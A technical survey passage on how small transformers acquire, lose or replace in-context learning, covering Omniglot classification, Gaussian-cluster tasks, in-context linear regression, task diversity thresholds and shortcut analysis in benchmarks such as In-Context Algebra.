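In a bursty sequence, the query's class and a second class each appear three times in the context, usually in different drawings, so choosing at random between the two repeated labels scores 50%. In a non-bursty sequence, the classes are chosen at random, so the query's class is almost always missing from the context and the model has to rely on labels it memorised in training.

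A model can solve every training sequence from memory, whatever the share of bursty sequences. Match-and-copy is enough on its own only when all the sequences are bursty. When 90% are, it solves only about nine in ten training sequences, and the model needs memory for the rest.

### Two separate tests

The in-context test includes four drawings of each of two characters that the model has never seen, with one character randomly labelled 0 and the other 1. Chan and colleagues compare only the model's scores for these two labels, so chance accuracy is 50% and copying a random label from the context does no better. The model did only slightly better on familiar characters with reassigned labels.

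The in-weights test shows eight different characters with their training labels, followed by a query from a ninth class. The context doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to recall it from its weights. Chance accuracy is about 1 in 1,600.

If every training sequence is bursty, the model has never seen a sequence like those in the in-weights test, so a low score may understate how much the model has stored in its weights.

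### What shifts the balance

Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' 12-layer transformers and reduced in-weights learning. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effects. With more classes, the model sees each one less often, but that doesn't fully explain the slower memorisation, because the model with 1,600 classes memorised more slowly even when compared at the same number of exposures per class.

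Giving each class several possible labels also helped, as long as each class kept the same label within a sequence. With ten equally likely labels per class, a model that relies only on memorised labels is right 10% of the time.

More surprisingly, in-context learning improved when the drawings within a class varied more. Variation makes both strategies harder, but it evidently hurt memorisation more.

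Unlike these changes, skewed class frequencies produced a model that was good at both kinds of learning. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the class with rank r is proportional to 1/r^α. With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the ten most common classes make up 29% of draws, so they appear often enough for a model to memorise them, while most draws still come from rarer classes. Models trained on this distribution memorised the common classes and used the context for new ones. With α = 2, the top ten make up 94% of draws, and in-context learning is worse.

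Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but the match may be a coincidence. Chan and colleagues measured accuracy between 400,000 and 500,000 training steps, and the best exponent could differ with other training settings.

Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never rose above chance on the in-context test, even after a search over training settings.

### A version with Gaussian clusters

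Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, replaced the images with random vectors. Each class k has a centre μₖ, and each item from that class is

x = (μₖ + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

where η is fresh noise with the same distribution as the centres. Two items from one class have an average cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + ε²), which is 0.99 at the default ε = 0.1 and 0.5 at ε = 1. The designer can set these parameters separately:

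| Parameter | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| K | Number of classes | Varied, often 256 to 1,024 |
| L | Number of labels, shared among the classes | 32 |
| N | Item–label pairs in the context | 8 |
| D | Dimensions of each item | 63 |
| ε | Variation within a class | 0.1 |
| B | Copies of the query's class in a bursty context | Varied, often 1 or 2 |
| p_B | Share of bursty sequences | Usually 1 |
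| α | Skew of the class frequencies | 0 |

A two-layer attention-only network with one head per layer, followed by a small classifier, reproduced the main Omniglot findings. More classes, more copies and more variation all favoured in-context learning, and α = 1 allowed both in-context and in-weights learning.

Chan and colleagues had found strong in-context learning with 90% bursty sequences, but Reddy's network ended up relying on its weights whenever some sequences were non-bursty. It could still learn both strategies if some training sequences used entirely new classes, so that neither strategy was enough for all the data.

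### The abrupt transition

On sequences that require in-context learning, the network improved slowly and then suddenly. During the slow phase, it learned to choose a label that appears in the context, without matching any items. This raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8 when all eight labels are different. Both attention heads took on their roles in the circuit only at the jump.

Reddy explains the jump with a model that has three numbers. The number u controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, v controls how strongly the query attends to the matching label, and w controls how well the classifier recognises the label it receives. The loss is

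log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

where

- z = w(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)
- z′ = we^y/(e^y + 2N)
- y = ve^u/(e^u + N)

All three numbers start at zero. While w is zero, changing u or v doesn't affect the loss, so only w can start to grow. As in Muşat and colleagues' item–label task, the model first learns to use the average of the whole context, which here shows roughly which labels are present. This lowers the loss from log L toward log N (from 3.47 toward 2.08 nats with the default settings). Once w is large enough, better attention also lowers the loss, and u and v grow quickly.

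If L equals N and every label appears once in every context, knowing which labels are present is useless, so the network has nothing to learn in the slow phase. A simplified version of the network then learned to use the context in only two of six runs, and the full network also became unreliable. Removing this shortcut may therefore also remove the step that helps the circuit form.

### In-context learning can fade

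Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million, using only bursty sequences. In-context accuracy peaked after step 500,000 and then fell back toward chance. The training loss kept falling, so it did not reveal the decline. At 32 sequences per step, each of the 1,600 classes would serve as the query about a million times over the full run.

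Changing the model's depth had no consistent effect. Adding classes or adding images per class raised the peak, but more classes slowed the decline while more images per class made it steeper. With the total number of images fixed at 256,000, 12,800 classes with 20 images each preserved in-context learning better than 1,600 classes with 160 each. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the peak and slowed the decline.

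Penalising large weights seemed to stop the decline in in-context learning within the training time tested, although the decline returned when the penalty was too strong. Singh and colleagues found that the penalty helped when applied to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, but not when applied to attention alone. This supports their view that in-context learning fades because it competes with stored associations.

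They also suggest why models eventually rely on memorised labels instead of the context. Attention never puts all its weight on the matching example, so a model that has memorised the labels may reach a slightly lower loss than one that copies them from the context, even if both always answer correctly.

More recent theories try to explain why in-context learning comes first. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe training as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A general rule is simpler, so the model learns it early. The more complex memorised solution takes over once the model has seen enough data for that solution's lower loss to outweigh its complexity. The time before this happens grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

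*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) makes a similar argument by counting parameters for sequences generated from a fixed set of topics. With 10 tokens and 100 topics, a rule that predicts from the token counts in the context requires estimating 100 parameters, while memorising the topics requires estimating 900.

Wurgaft and colleagues found transience in a Gaussian classification task similar to Reddy's, although Reddy had seen none. They also found it in a task where the model only has to estimate the proportions of different balls in an urn from a series of draws. Counting balls doesn't require an induction head, so an account based on that circuit can't explain every case of transience.

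Transience also requires that the training tasks be few enough to memorise. In its main experiments, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) trains on about 410 million different sets of class vectors, far too many to memorise.

### Memory that needs the label in the context

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning relies on more than memorised labels. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on 12,800 Omniglot classes. Each query followed two image–label pairs, one of which always came from the query's class.

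They used four tests. Suppose that in training the images X, Y and Z have the labels 24, 25 and 26. The table shows what an ideal version of each strategy would score. Except in the in-weights test, scoring is restricted to the two labels in the context.

| Sequence | Context | Query and answer | Match-and-copy | Plain memory | Memory limited to labels in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | X → 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
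| In-context test | X 0, Y 1 | X → 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| In-weights test | Y 25, Z 26 | X → 24 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Label-available test | Y 24, Z 26 | X → 24 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Flipped-label test | X 25, Y 24 | X → 25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

After long training, the transformer scored 98.7% on the label-available test and close to 0% on the flipped-label test, as a model relying on either kind of memory would. On the in-weights test it scored 0.08%, which is negligible, though above the chance level of 0.008%. It had learned which label belongs to each image, but could use this knowledge only if the label was in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. The original pair of tests doesn't detect it, because a model that relies on it scores about chance on both.

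The strategy resembles the copying from stored pairs that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer language models. Here, the second-layer heads attend from the query to its training label and copy that label, regardless of which image it now follows. A one-layer transformer learned the same strategy but never learned to match images.

### A circuit shared by two strategies

The two-layer transformer used both strategies at once from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. During this period, each label in the first-layer heads gradually shifted from attending to the image before it, as in the usual two-head circuit, to attending mostly to itself.

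The second layer hardly changed. Singh and colleagues took the weights of this layer and the output layer from the end of training and put them into earlier checkpoints. Except in checkpoints from the very start of training, the models behaved almost as before, including those that still relied on in-context learning.

This is possible if the second layer always compares the query with whatever the first layer has stored at each label. Early on, this is the image before the label in the context. Later, it may be a typical image of the label's class, recalled from the weights. In either case, the second layer finds the best match and copies its label. Singh and colleagues believe this is what happens but couldn't verify it directly.

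Sharing the second layer seems to help in-context learning emerge. When new labels were assigned in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the same small transformer got stuck and learned very slowly. It learned quickly when its second layer was copied from the end of the earlier run and kept fixed.

That layer might have been useful only because the earlier run had already gone through a phase of in-context learning. To check, they trained another model on sequences that only context-constrained memory could solve. Second layers taken from this model after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still made in-context learning possible, but earlier and later ones did not. When they switched a model that had fully developed this memory to ordinary bursty data, in-context learning never appeared.

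"Coopetition" refers to this mixture of cooperation and competition. The strategies share the second layer but need the first layer to do different things.

### A mathematical model of the competition

The mathematical model reduces the transformer to four vectors, a, b, c and d, which gradient descent adjusts toward the target values a*, b*, c* and d*. The vectors a, b and c together stand for in-context learning, and d, b and c for context-constrained memory. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer. The errors of the two strategies are

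E₁ = ‖a*⊗b*⊗c* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

E₂ = ‖d*⊗b*⊗c* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

Here ⊗ forms every product of one entry from each vector, so a strategy works only if all three of its parts are right. The total loss is

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a⊗d‖²

The errors are multiplied together, so either strategy can bring the first term to zero if μ = 0, but only memory can if μ is positive. The last term penalises having a and d active together, which represents competition for the first layer.

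Singh and colleagues gave d 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each so that memory would develop more slowly. They set μ and α to 0.1. In simulations, in-context learning appeared first and helped train b and c. Then d grew and a shrank back to zero. When they set μ to zero, in-context learning usually persisted.

The equation assumes that memory is slower than in-context learning, competes with it and is better in the end, so it is no surprise that in-context learning fades. Stronger evidence comes from the model's prediction that in-context learning should last if memory no longer has an advantage.

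### Exact copies in the context

In ordinary training sequences, match-and-copy requires comparing two different drawings of a character, while memory requires comparing the query with something that never changes. Singh and colleagues removed match-and-copy's disadvantage by making the context image identical to the query. The model was still trained on all 20 drawings of each character, so the labels were no easier to memorise. With this change, in-context learning persisted both in the small transformer and in a 12-layer model with eight pairs per sequence.

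This can be reconciled with the earlier finding that more varied drawings favour in-context learning, because variation between sequences makes labels harder to memorise, whereas variation within a sequence makes images harder to match. A designer should therefore control the two kinds of variation separately. The test should still use different drawings of the same character, because a model can match identical images without recognising the character.

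Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, found that exact copies matter even more for photographs and textures. On the image datasets CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and DTD, their transformers learned nothing from the context when the sequences were bursty but had no exact copies of the query. With exact copies in the context, the transformers learned to classify new classes well. On Omniglot, a single copy was enough.

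They argue that matching and attending to the previous token each become useful only once the other works. An exact copy makes matching almost trivial, so the previous-token head can form first. Attention patterns in a small model showed a clear previous-token head only when training included copies, which supports this argument.

They also made memorisation less reliable by giving the query's class a wrong label in 20% of sequences, consistently within each sequence. This produced in-context learning with only 200 Omniglot classes, where bursty sequences had failed.

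On a harder problem, classifying imagined movements from recordings of brain activity, they tested models on three new datasets. Chance was about 33%.

| Training sequences | BNCI | HGD | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty | 33.5% | 33.2% | 33.8% |
| Bursty, with swapped labels | 35.2% | 34.8% | 38.8% |
| Bursty, with swapped labels and exact copies | 37.6% | 39.7% | 47.7% |

Even the best results are modest, and copies don't guarantee that in-context learning lasts. It still faded in Bratulić and colleagues' three-layer model, possibly because 10% of their training sequences were non-bursty, which kept rewarding memorisation. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, used only bursty sequences.

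Relying too much on similar examples can also cause problems. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned language models on tasks such as translation, with solved examples in each prompt. The models gradually lost the ability to use a helpful example when the examples in training were random. When the examples were always similar to the query, the models usually learned less in their weights and became somewhat more likely to copy answers from examples that didn't match. Mixing random and similar examples largely avoided both problems.

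### Opposite verdicts from the same task

The strategy changes during training, so the conclusion depends on when it is measured. In the two-pair task, the flipped-label test would show that match-and-copy is the dominant strategy early in training and that memory is dominant at the end. Even the later result might change with more training. When Singh and colleagues added feed-forward layers and used five drawings per class, in-context learning faded and then returned.

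The choice of test also affects when a decline becomes visible. In a 2023 side experiment with 12,800 classes, accuracy was already falling on the flipped-label test but not on the ordinary in-context test. The ordinary test uses new labels such as 0 and 1, so the model has no memorised answer to compete with the one in context, and even a weakened matching circuit can succeed.

Comparisons between architectures have the same problem. Kapl and colleagues trained several transformers on the Omniglot task for 40 million steps. One model reused four layers three times, and another grew from four layers to 12 during training. Both kept more in-context learning than an ordinary 12-layer model but memorised less. The grown model behaved much like an ordinary four-layer model, so its advantage may come from starting shallow rather than from growing.

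When Kapl and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, the ordinary 12-layer model learned later than the others, but all of them were close to 100% accuracy after a million steps. The 12-layer model would therefore look worse at in-context learning if it were tested early in training, but almost the same as the others at the end.

Small changes to the images can matter as much as training time. Bratulić and colleagues found that using a pretrained image encoder stopped in-context learning from emerging with 1,600 classes, presumably because it made the labels too easy to memorise. In-context learning did emerge in the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues, which also used a pretrained encoder but had eight times as many classes. The extra classes may have made up for the easier images. When Singh and colleagues cut the data to 1,600 classes with five drawings each, in-context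 learning no longer appeared.

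## Regression and tasks that must be inferred from examples

In few-shot classification, a model can copy the right label from the context or recall it from its weights. Neither generally works in regression, because the answer is a number that has probably not appeared in the context or in training. The model has to infer the rule behind the examples and apply it to a new input.

### Linear regression in context

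The standard version comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. For every sequence, they draw a new weight vector w and new inputs from a standard normal distribution in d = 20 dimensions. The model sees k solved examples and a new input x:

x₁, w·x₁, …, x_k, w·x_k, x → w·x

The score is the squared error divided by d, so a model that always answers zero scores about 1. With 20 examples and no noise, w can be calculated exactly. With k < 20 examples, there is no information about w in the directions the examples don't cover, so the best possible error is 1 − k/20.

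A 12-layer transformer reached an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorised weight vectors can't explain this, because even if the model picked the best of its 32 million training vectors for each test sequence, its error would be about 0.2.

### Comparing predictions with known methods

In regression tasks, a designer can compare the model's predictions with those of several well-understood statistical methods. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the example inputs, and y the list of their outputs.

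- Least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the examples, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. If several fit perfectly, it takes the smallest.
- Ridge regression pulls the weights toward zero, giving (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy. This is the best possible method when w is standard normal and the outputs contain noise of variance σ².
- Nearest neighbour copies the output of the closest example, or averages the outputs of the closest few.

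In a one-dimensional case with w = 2 and noise of variance 0.25, suppose the examples are x = 1 with output 2.5 and x = 2 with output 3.5. The query is x = 3, so the noiseless answer is 6. Least squares estimates the weight as 9.5/5 = 1.9 and predicts 5.7. Ridge regression estimates it as 9.5/5.25 ≈ 1.81 and predicts 5.4. Nearest neighbour predicts 3.5.

Garg and colleagues' data had no noise, so least squares was the best method, and the transformer's error stayed close to it for any number of examples. To rule out nearest neighbour, they fixed the sign of each coordinate across the example inputs, which usually put the query in a different region of space. The error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004, far below the error nearest neighbour would give.

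Another of their tests can't distinguish nearest neighbour from least squares. When the query repeated one of ten examples, the error was 0.001. Nearest neighbour would explain this because it copies the example's output, but least squares also reproduces noiseless examples exactly. With noisy examples, the two methods would have given different answers. In the one-dimensional case, nearest neighbour predicts 3.5 for a repeated query of x = 2, and least squares predicts 3.8.

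The transformer also stops matching least squares when the inputs are scaled differently from those in training. With 40 examples, least squares is exact at any input scale, but the transformer's error rose to 0.58 when Garg and colleagues tripled the inputs and to 0.30 when they divided them by three. So the model had learned something that behaves like least squares on the training distribution but not elsewhere.

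What a transformer learns depends on the distribution of problems it is trained on. When trained on problems where only three of the 20 weights were nonzero, a transformer had an error of 0.09 on such problems after ten in-context examples. Least squares would have an error of about 0.5. The transformer was close to Lasso, a method designed for sparse weights, which had an error of 0.08.

### Do transformers run gradient descent?

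Many methods lead to the least-squares answer, and researchers disagree about which of them transformers use. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves w in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. With N examples and a learning rate η, the first step gives

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

The prediction for a new input x is then (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). A single head of linear attention can compute this sum, with x as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the yᵢ as values.

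Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained a single layer of linear attention on noiseless regression problems with ten examples in ten dimensions. Each token held an input together with its output. The layer's loss equalled that of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched those they had constructed by hand, and its errors grew in step with those of gradient descent on larger inputs. These results are strong evidence that a single layer of linear attention learns to perform a step of gradient descent.

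Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent run for as many steps as they had layers. They matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for differences in scale between directions. For a five-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues had to fit two numbers per layer, and rescaling no longer made the weights match the construction.

A two-layer model given inputs and outputs as separate tokens matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Its first layer began to combine neighbouring tokens just before the loss fell, apparently having learned to pair inputs with outputs much as a previous-token head would.

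Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue against gradient descent as the explanation. They trained 12-layer transformers with ordinary attention on the 20-dimensional task. They then froze each model and trained a new output layer for every depth to get a prediction after each layer. For each prediction, they looked for the number of steps of a known method that produced the most similar errors.

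An iterative form of Newton's method, which approximates the inverse of XᵀX, fit best. In one dimension, XᵀX is a number s, and each iteration replaces the current estimate m of 1/s with 2m − sm². This squares the relative error, so an error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.06, then 0.004. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate multiplies the error by the same factor each time, so an error of 0.5 might become 0.25, then 0.125.

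From the third layer to the ninth, each transformer layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the one before. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the layers grew exponentially, and some layers added the equivalent of hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues also gave half the input directions 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations.

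The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that deep transformers are faster than plain gradient descent, and Fu and colleagues note a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method. They don't insist that the model uses Newton's method, because BFGS, another fast method, showed the same pattern. Their hand-built transformer needs one layer per Newton iteration plus eight more, so 12 layers would allow only four iterations, and the trained model must be doing something different. Their evidence comes from predictions, whereas von Oswald and colleagues compared weights, though convincingly only for very shallow models.

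*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) casts doubt on both accounts. It tested a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 equations and five unknowns, changing the distribution of the outputs but not the inputs. Gradient descent should still work after this change, but the transformer generalised poorly, so it was probably not running any standard numerical algorithm.

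Building a transformer by hand shows only that suitable weights exist, so it can't establish which algorithm a trained model uses. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that approximate least squares and ridge regression. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs one that solves least squares without gradient descent, and acknowledges that trained models may have found other solvers. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), still calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "unclear".

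The architecture matters too. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM on the same task, and its errors were much larger than the transformer's. It fitted recent examples better than early ones, as does online gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example and then discards that example.

### Few or many training tasks

In the experiments so far, every sequence had a new weight vector. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew M weight vectors once and used only those in training. The inputs and noise were still new each time. As with a fixed set of Markov chains, the best predictor for the training data is then an average over the M remembered tasks, weighted by how well each fits the context. The share of stored task w⁽ⁱ⁾ is proportional to

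exp(−Σ(yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the only training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3. Their squared errors on the two examples are 4.5 and 6.5, which gives them shares of 98% and 2%. The average weight is therefore 1.04 and the prediction is 3.1, although the noiseless answer is 6. Ridge regression, which assumes no particular set of tasks, predicts 5.4.

Raventós and colleagues used eight-dimensional regression tasks with up to 16 examples and noise of variance 0.25. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the remembered-task average and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it moved toward ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the remembered-task average. It could do this only because it did not minimise its training loss, since the remembered-task average is always at least as good on the training tasks.

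They located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by training on more sequences without adding tasks. Extra training moved the model's predictions toward the remembered-task average below the threshold and toward ridge regression above it. Longer training therefore hurts performance on new tasks only below the threshold, though a model there can already do fairly well on them. In Garg and colleagues' noiseless task, training on 10,000 weight vectors was enough to bring the error close to that of training on unlimited tasks.

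The number of tasks needed depends on the dimension of the problem, the size of the model and how it is trained. It rose to about 32,768 in 16 dimensions and 65,536 in 32 dimensions, a modest increase given how much larger the space of tasks becomes. A smaller transformer needed 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, and making that model deeper or wider raised the number. Penalising large weights lowered the number needed but also made predictions worse.

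*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies outputs that depend on the input through a single projection, and finds that training on more tasks narrows the gap in accuracy between training tasks and new ones. With a kernel learner, accuracy on new tasks improved at the expense of the training tasks, while with a feature learner the main effect was better accuracy on new tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that the outcome for mixtures of Markov chains also depends jointly on capacity and diversity.

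### Whether the threshold lasts

A model above the threshold might not have trained long enough to memorise its tasks. Raventós and colleagues checked this with their smaller transformer. Below the threshold, it first approached ridge regression and then moved away, and quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled how long it trained before moving away. Near the threshold, it instead kept approaching ridge regression, even when they trained it four times as long.

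Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that this continues indefinitely. Their trade-off between loss and complexity implies that the model switches from the general to the memorised solution after roughly

N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

training steps. C measures how much more complex the memorised solution is, ΔL is its advantage in training loss, and γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. More tasks raise C and lower ΔL, so both changes delay the switch. If α is 0.5, halving ΔL makes it take four times as long. An apparent threshold could therefore be a delay longer than the experiment. Only if the two solutions make practically the same predictions does the delay become infinite.

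Their direct evidence comes from their urn task, where models trained on many urns still drifted slowly toward memorisation. That doesn't refute the regression result, but training four times as long isn't enough to rule out a similar drift. The account also fits regression well, explaining 97% of the variance in the transformer's predictions on average. But they fitted and tested it on training tasks, so it's still unclear how well it predicts behaviour on new tasks.

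### New regions of the task space

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested tasks from a region that training never covered. Each task is a ten-dimensional weight vector of length one, so it is a point on a sphere. The training tasks lie within an angle φ of a fixed direction, and the test tasks can lie anywhere on the sphere.

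When φ was below about 120°, the transformer did well inside the training region and worse outside it. Above 120°, it did about equally well everywhere. With noise of variance 0.25, this change happened at about 135°. To generalise, the transformer again had to depart from the best predictor for the training distribution, because that predictor's estimate of the weights can't leave the training region.

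In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere and a 135° cap more than 99%, so the switch came only when training covered nearly all possible tasks. Still, test tasks near the opposite pole were at least 55° from any training task, so the model wasn't simply relying on a similar training task. Some generalisation appeared with much smaller caps. Models trained on a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of the sphere, did better outside it than the best predictor for their training distribution.

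Specialisation can easily look like skill on a benchmark. With few examples, models trained on narrow caps beat least squares on tasks from the same cap, because training had already narrowed down where the weights lay. When Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048, they found three outcomes: success only on the training tasks, success on new tasks from the same cap, and success everywhere. A benchmark needs separate test sets to tell these outcomes apart.

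### Boolean functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) study in-context learning of discrete functions using Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to a single bit. How well a shortcut scores depends on the function. An "and" of three input bits is 1 for only one in eight random inputs, so always answering 0 is right 87.5% of the time. Parity is 1 when an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, which happens for half of all inputs, so always answering 0 scores 50%. Nearest neighbour also does poorly on parity, because changing one relevant bit always changes the answer.

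String length matters as well. With four bits there are only 16 inputs, so a random query repeats one of ten random examples 48% of the time. A model could then use match-and-copy instead of inferring the function. With 20 bits, such repeats almost never happen.

### Recognising which task applies

In another kind of inference, the model has already learned all the tasks and must identify which one the examples come from. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) adapts Reddy's classification task for this purpose. The benchmark has 64 classes, 32 labels, and three tasks that each assign labels to the classes differently. A sequence shows four item–label pairs from one task and then a query, whose class appears among the four only by chance.

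The assignments never change, so the model can memorise all 192 pairs and use the context only to choose which task applies. A perfect score is therefore evidence that the model can choose among remembered tasks, as the remembered-task average does in regression, but not that it could learn a fourth task.

A two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer learned in three stages, each with its own attention pattern:

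| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | Query only |
| About 75% | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself | Query and labels |
| 100% | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the labels | Query and complete pairs |

At the first plateau, the model can only guess among the three labels it has memorised for the query. If these always differed, it would be right 33% of the time. If each task assigns labels independently, two of the three sometimes match, and the best guess is right about 36% of the time.

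To check that these patterns cause the plateaus, Minegishi and colleagues trained models that could use only one stage's attention patterns. Each levelled off at that stage's accuracy, and the model with the final patterns reached 100% in a single jump. They also shuffled the labels among the four examples, which breaks up the pairs but keeps the same set of labels. Accuracy on shuffled sequences rose at the second stage, as expected if the model was using the labels without their items.

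The stages are easy to miss in larger models. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly even though one head went through the label-reading stage before learning to use complete pairs. The other head relied on the query alone.

### What the labels give away

A simplified version with two tasks shows why reading only the labels helps. There are K classes and K labels, each task assigns every label to exactly one class, and no class has the same label in both tasks. The context contains examples from four different classes, none of which is the query's class.

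Suppose the query's label is 5 in the first task and 9 in the second, and the examples come from the first task. Label 5 can't appear in the context, because only the query's class has it. Label 9 belongs to exactly one of the other K − 1 classes, and four of these are in the context, so it appears with probability 4/(K − 1). If it does, the model can rule out 9 as the answer and choose 5 without knowing which item the 9 belonged to. Otherwise, it has to guess between the two. Its accuracy is

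4/(K − 1) + ½(1 − 4/(K − 1)) = ½ + 2/(K − 1)

| Classes | Chance of ruling out an option | Accuracy from labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 79% |
| 16 | 27% | 63% |
| 32 | 13% | 56% |
| 64 | 6% | 53% |

Minegishi and colleagues trained models limited to the label-reading patterns with 8, 16 and 32 classes, and the models' accuracy closely matched the formula. Changing only the number of classes thus cuts the shortcut's gain over guessing from 29 percentage points to 3, while a model that uses complete pairs can still score 100%. With N examples and K classes, the gain is N/(2(K − 1)), so keeping it to five points or less requires at least 10N + 1 classes, or 41 for four examples.

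The formula doesn't explain the 75% plateau in the main task, which has three tasks and twice as many classes as labels. A likely reason is that some labels are more common in one task than another. If each class draws its label independently, a task with 64 classes has a 13% chance of leaving any given label unused. Four labels from the context would then rule out a particular wrong task about 43% of the time. With 256 classes, this clue nearly disappears because almost every task uses every label.

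During training with 32 classes, the model tended to skip the first plateau and go straight to using the labels. With 128 or 256 classes, it skipped the label stage and went from using only the query to using complete pairs.

Unequal task frequencies create a different shortcut. If the three tasks appear in the ratio 1 : ½ : ⅓, a model that always applies the most common one is right at least about 55% of the time. In Minegishi and colleagues' experiment with this ratio, the model memorised the most common task first. The average accuracy hardly showed this, so a benchmark has to report accuracy for each task.

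## Measuring how far shortcuts can solve a dataset

With four key–value pairs, we can calculate what each shortcut scores by hand. That becomes hard when a dataset mixes sequence lengths, repeated keys and several kinds of query. It is easier to write each strategy as a short program and run it on the data:

1. Write a program for every strategy that could produce right answers, including the target mechanism. The program should always answer, but note when its answer is only a guess.
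2. Run the programs on a few thousand training and test sequences, separately for each sequence length. With 2,000 sequences, the standard error is at most 1.1 percentage points.
3. Record the share of sequences each program solves on its own, then the share it adds after the others have run.
4. Generate test sequences on which the strategies give different answers, and count how often the trained model agrees with each.

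The first three steps need no trained model, so they can expose a bad dataset before anyone spends compute on it.

### In-Context Algebra

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) did much of this for a task based on finite groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. The operation is associative, an identity element leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse.

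Each sequence lists products of group elements, such as "ab=c", and the model has to complete the last one. The training groups have three to ten elements. A cyclic group works like a clock with one hour per element, while a dihedral group consists of the rotations and reflections of a triangle, square or pentagon. Sixteen tokens stand for the elements, and their meanings change from one sequence to the next, so "a" may be the identity in one and a reflection in another. A sequence can also mix several groups, each with its own tokens.

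Here is a shortened version of one of their examples, where the answer is a:

pf=p, ee=n, ae=f, pp=e, pn=f, pe=

Todd and colleagues wrote programs for five strategies:

- Verbatim copying looks for an earlier "pe=" and finds none.
- Commutative copying looks for "ep=" and finds none.
- Identity recognition learns from "pf=p" that f is the identity. This would help only if the query contained f.
- Closure-based cancellation lists the tokens that share a fact with p or e, which are p, e, f, a and n. In a group, combining p with different elements always gives different results, so the answer can't be p, e or f, which already follow other facts starting with p. The facts with e in second place rule out n in the same way, which leaves a.
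- Associative composition chains facts together. If xu=v, uw=y and vw=z, then xy = x(uw) = (xu)w = vw = z. No such chain exists here.

They ran the programs in this order on 2,000 sequences, trying each one only on sequences the earlier programs hadn't solved. They repeated this on sequences with both the queried fact and its reverse removed. The figures below are areas under the curve of coverage against context length, so they average over short and long contexts.

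| Strategy | Random sequences | Copying removed |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | – |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | – |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All five programs | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| Trained model's accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% |

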